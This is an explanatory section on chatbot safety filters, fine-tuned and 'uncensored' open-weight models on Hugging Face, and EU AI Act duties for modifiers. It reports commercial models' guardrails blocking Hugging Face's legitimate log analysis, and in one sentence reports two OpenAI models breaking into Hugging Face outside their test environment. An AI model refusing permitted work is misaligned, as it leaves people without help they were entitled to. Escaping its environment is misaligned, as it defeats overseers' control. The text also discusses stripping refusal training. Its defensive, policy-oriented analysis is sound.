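Filters can block some of the remaining harmful answers. A filter is a separate program that checks each request before it reaches the chat model and each answer before it reaches the user. If the model gives harmful answers to 16% of harmful requests and the filter catches 80% of those, users still get harmful answers to about 3% of harmful requests.

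Real filters vary enormously. Qi and colleagues ran several on 100 explicitly harmful requests and the harmful answers to them:

| Filter | Requests flagged | Answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 17% | 21% |
| Perspective API | 4% | 17% |
| Detoxify | 6% | 27% |

GPT-4 flagged all 100 examples when given a written policy and a scoring guide. The three tools in the table are from 2023 or earlier, and Perspective and Detoxify detect toxic language, so they can miss harmful text that is politely worded, such as a guide to fraud. A language model that evaluates meaning is a much better filter, but it makes every reply slower and more expensive.

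A filter protects only the service that runs it. Anyone who downloads the model's weights can run the model without the filter, and people can also deliberately remove its safety training.

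## Who checks a fine-tuned model before people use it?

Often only the person who made it does. Anyone can upload a fine-tuned model to Hugging Face without testing its safety, and the EU's rules for general-purpose models require safety tests only for the most powerful ones. The last check is usually left to whoever deploys the model, and they may have very little information to judge it by.

### What comes with the download

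An official release usually has a *model card*, a page that describes the model, its test results and its limits. It often also has a long technical report. For example, Microsoft AI published safety results for MAI-Thinking-1, and the Olmo team reported a safety score after each stage of training.

In the EU, developers also have to keep documents for the authorities. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, these must include details of the model's architecture, training process, data, computing resources and energy use. Developers must give a second set of documents to companies that build products on the model. These cover the model's intended tasks and how to connect it to other software.

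Hugging Face's training software can automatically generate the model card for a quick fine-tune. The card lists the parent model, the learning rate and the loss, with "More information needed" under intended uses and training data. If the uploader never fills in these sections, readers learn nothing about what the model refuses. Careful outside teams document their models much better. Tülu 3, for instance, came with its data, code and safety scores.

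There doesn't seem to be a good count of how many fine-tunes come with any safety results, but people have counted models whose makers deliberately removed the refusals. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) examined 8,608 repositories (the online folders that hold a model's files) to track such models. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to a report carried by the radio station WYSU (2026). Stokel-Walker (2026) put the number at more than 6,500 in July, in an article for the news site Transformer titled *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*.

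These numbers aren't directly comparable because they depend on how one searches. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* that uncensored models are hard to identify among the huge number of models on the site. One model can also have many repositories, since people upload compressed copies.

Even 6,500 is only about 0.3% of the two million public models on Hugging Face. The counts also miss models that lost some of their refusals by accident, as described in the previous section. Someone who tuned a model on ordinary data has no reason to tag it as uncensored, and unless they test it before and after tuning, they won't know that anything changed. People who remove refusals deliberately can be better informed, and one of them advertises that a model refuses just 7.5% of harmful requests.

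### Who is responsible?

At least four parties have a hand in a fine-tuned chatbot, and each of them can check different things. The last column gives the main duties under the EU's AI Act when the model is a typical small fine-tune:

| | What they can check or control | Duties under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the original model | Pretraining data, original safety tests, licence | Documents, copyright policy, public summary of training data |
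| Person who tuned it | New data, settings, tests before and after | Usually none for the model |
| Host, such as Hugging Face | Whether to list, label or remove the model | Doesn't count as the model's provider |
| Company that builds the chatbot | System prompt, filters, actual users | Rules for AI systems |

Under the AI Act, the provider of a model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name. Offering a model as a free download can count as putting it on the market. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), when a developer uploads a model to someone else's repository, the provider is the developer rather than the host.

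A separate set of rules covers *AI systems*, meaning finished products such as a chatbot with an interface. *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, notes that the provider of the system and the provider of the model can be different companies, each with its own duties. Since August 2026, a company that launches a chatbot in the EU has had to design it so that users know they are talking to a machine, unless that is obvious. The requirement applies whether the model came from Meta or a hobbyist. Much stricter rules will cover sensitive uses such as hiring and education from December 2027.

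Maria Basso of the World Economic Forum told Gao (2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*) that it is hard to set up a single clear chain of responsibility for AI. She said the company offering the final product and the company behind the underlying technology should share responsibility.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), another law firm's analysis, suggests settling the question by contract. That can work between two companies, but a hobbyist who downloads a model from a stranger has nobody to negotiate with.

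### The one-third criterion

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of the new version. The AI Act doesn't specify when this happens, so the European Commission sets out its own test in the guidelines. The modification has to cause a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, which roughly means large-scale harm from the most capable models. As an indication of such a change, the Commission uses computing power:

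$$\frac{C_{\text{modification}}}{C_{\text{original}}} > \frac{1}{3}$$

Here $C$ is the number of operations used in training. In the earlier estimate, $C \approx 6ND$, the number of weights $N$ is the same in the numerator and denominator, so it cancels. Ordinary full fine-tuning therefore meets the criterion if it uses more than a third as many tokens as the original training.

If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, a fixed number replaces it, which is a third of 10²³ operations for most models and a third of 10²⁵ if the original model counts as having systemic risk.

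Take a model with 8 billion weights, pretrained on 15 trillion tokens:

| | Operations |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| One third of that | 2.4 × 10²³ |
| Fixed number, if the original figure is unknown | 3.3 × 10²² |
| The quick fine-tune costed earlier | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ |

The quick fine-tune is about 67,000 times too small to meet the criterion and about 9,000 times too small to reach even the fixed number. To meet the criterion, its maker would have to train on 5 trillion tokens, which would cost roughly $420,000 to $500,000 at the speed and prices used earlier.

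The fixed number could matter to larger outside projects. RadixArk's 63,000 GPU-hours on DaisyRose would come to about 9 × 10²² operations at that speed, nearly three times the lower fixed number, though reinforcement learning rarely runs so efficiently. But RadixArk can probably roughly estimate how much compute Alibaba used to train the original model, and a third of that is almost certainly far more than RadixArk used.

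A modifier who becomes a provider has only limited duties. They have to document the changes, adopt a copyright policy for the new data and publish a summary of that data. If they release the model under a free and open-source licence, they don't have to provide the technical documentation. Safety evaluations, adversarial testing and incident reports are compulsory only for models with systemic risk. The AI Act presumes that a model may belong in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 14 times what the 8-billion-weight model took to pretrain. The developer of that model therefore wouldn't have to run these tests either, unless the Commission designated the model as having systemic risk. Much of the safety testing behind small official releases is voluntary.

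The Commission chose a relative threshold because it treats large and small models alike. It expects few modifications to meet the threshold at present and describes the criterion as mainly forward-looking. The threshold is sensible for paperwork about training data, since a tiny dataset needs little of it. But it is nearly useless as a measure of safety, because a few hours of tuning can remove a model's refusals with very little compute.

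The one-third figure in the guidelines is only indicative, and the underlying test is whether the change was significant. Stripping the safeguards from a very powerful model might change its systemic risk a great deal while using almost no computing power. Under the Commission's firmer *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they pass the one-third mark. Neither text is legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative answer.

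Customers who tune a model through a company's online service may never hold the weights. The Commission decides case by case whether the customer or the company made the modification, and treats control of the weights as an important factor.

### What changed in 2026

The criterion seems to have stayed the same. The European Commission still gave the one-third figure in its AI Act FAQ in April 2026. The Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act in July, mostly by postponing the rules for high-risk systems. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) covers these amendments and lists no change to the criterion.

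On 2 August 2026, the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. The office still prefers to talk to companies first and plans to use its formal powers when that isn't enough.

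Companies that build on a model can now also complain to the AI Office about a provider's poor documentation. This is little help with a typical fine-tune, because its maker was never required to provide that documentation.

### What developers do before release

A company that releases open weights knows that strangers will tune them, and that some will try to remove the safeguards. So the company needs to test the model's refusals and also find out what the model could do without them.

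Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous the model could become if someone fine-tuned it for harm. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how the company's researchers trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, which they call *malicious fine-tuning*. The fine-tuned model was weaker than o3, an OpenAI model below the company's threshold for high risk in both areas. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but it didn't substantially advance the frontier. These findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

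This is a much better test than asking the finished model a list of harmful questions, but it has weaknesses. OpenAI was judging its own product, and the result depends on the training methods of 2025. People can later apply better methods to the same weights, which OpenAI can no longer take back. The test also compares the model with other open models, so the standard changes as new ones come out. If every developer releases a model that is only slightly more dangerous than the last one, the total increase can become large without any single release looking reckless.

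Microsoft was more cautious with Phi-4 and released the instruct model without its base, reportedly because of safety concerns. Outsiders therefore have to start from a model that already refuses some requests. This removes the easiest way to get a model with no safety training, but people can still tune the refusals away. Withholding the base also prevents outside researchers from comparing it with the official release, a kind of comparison used often in earlier sections.

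### Terms on training data

Developers also try to control fine-tuning through contracts. OpenAI's terms bar customers from using its models' output to develop competing models, and Anthropic has a similar rule. Databricks avoided such restrictions by having employees write the training data for Dolly 2.0. Open-weight licences vary. Meta lets people train other models on the output of Llama 3.1, but anyone who publishes such a model must put "Llama" at the start of its name. DeepSeek's licence for R1 permits distillation.

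The legal position is less clear when someone downloads a dataset that a stranger generated with GPT-4. The downloader may never have agreed to OpenAI's terms, and the stranger's licence for the dataset doesn't necessarily settle the matter. A business that wants to sell the resulting model would be wise to ask a lawyer.

These terms protect the AI company's business but don't make a fine-tune safer. They may also make its documentation worse, since a tuner who isn't sure the data was allowed has a reason not to say where it came from.

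### What Hugging Face allows

Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code, and the company can remove or disable content that breaks the rules. But a model that doesn't refuse requests isn't necessarily *designed* for these purposes, so the policy leaves many cases unclear.

In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down an uncensored version of the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3. The version's maker had explicitly marketed it for offensive cyber operations. Stokel-Walker found that the maker's account still offered several other uncensored models a month later, including another version of GLM-5.3. Other accounts continued to advertise models for offensive security. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one model and left the rest.

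Hugging Face appears to act on some of the most blatant labels. Uploaders can easily evade a policy enforced that way by deleting a few words from the description, without changing the weights.

AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* reports a near absence of safeguards on Spaces, the part of Hugging Face where people run models in the browser. The report is about sexual images made without consent, so it doesn't measure how Hugging Face handles chat models.

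### The case for open fine-tuning

Most people who tune models have ordinary reasons. Official releases often handle small languages poorly, and projects such as EstLLM exist because Estonian speakers can tune models themselves. A hospital can tune and run a model on its own machines without sending patient records to another company. Researchers also need to be free to tune models, since much of what we know about how tuning damages safety comes from experiments on open-weight models.

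Dependence on a few suppliers is another concern. In July 2026, according to Gao, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into Hugging Face on their own, outside their test environment. When Hugging Face asked commercial models to help analyse its logs, the models' guardrails blocked the requests, so it switched to an open-weight model, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). Andrew Ng, in The Batch's *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, takes this as clear evidence that open models make cyber defence easier and so increase safety.

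Attackers can also download the same models. Stokel-Walker cites tests by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 exploited known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In a separate test, the model complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were removed. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, calls uncensored models "certainly problematic". Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, replies that the tool merely turns a model into "an answering machine".

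Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, draws a more useful distinction between removing safeguards, which determined criminals can do themselves, and offering the resulting model to everyone. Most of the benefits above would remain if hosts were stricter about what they distribute, since a hospital, for example, doesn't need untested models to be available to everyone.

Some checks would also be cheap. A host could run a few hundred harmful and harmless questions through each new fine-tune and its parent, then print both results on the model card. For a small model, this might take ten minutes of GPU time, or about 50 cents, plus the cost of grading. At 50 cents each, testing the million or so models on Hugging Face with at least 200 downloads would cost around $500,000, and less in practice, since many of them aren't language models. Large models would cost more to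 run. The test wouldn't stop people who remove refusals on purpose, but others could learn from it that they had removed them by accident.

### Checks a deployer can make

Until hosts do something like this, a company that wants to use someone else's fine-tune has to do the work itself. A careful one would go through roughly these steps:

1. **Trace the model's ancestry.** Follow the parent links back to an official release, and read the documentation there. If the chain breaks, or the training data is a mystery, it is usually better to use the official model or repeat the tuning with known data.
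2. **Check the licences** of the weights and the data, and the terms of any model that generated the data.
3. **Be careful with the files themselves.** Some older formats for model weights can run hidden code when a program loads them. The safetensors format stores only the numbers. Some models also ask the user to run custom code, which someone should read first. Keep a copy of the exact version tested, because the uploader can replace the files later.
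4. **Test the fine-tune next to its parent**, as the previous section describes. If the fine-tune is less safe and only slightly better at the job, use the parent.
5. **Add a filter that fits the product.** OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model, lets developers write their own safety policy for it to apply, as Pistilli and Kaffee, in *Toward Community-Governed Safety*, describe. The filter needs testing too.
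6. **Write down what the chatbot is for, and what it is not for.** Under the Commission's draft guidance from May 2026, a system that its provider presents as broadly applicable, without excluding high-risk uses, counts as high-risk.
7. **Give users a way to report bad answers**, and make one person responsible for reading the reports and switching the model off if necessary.
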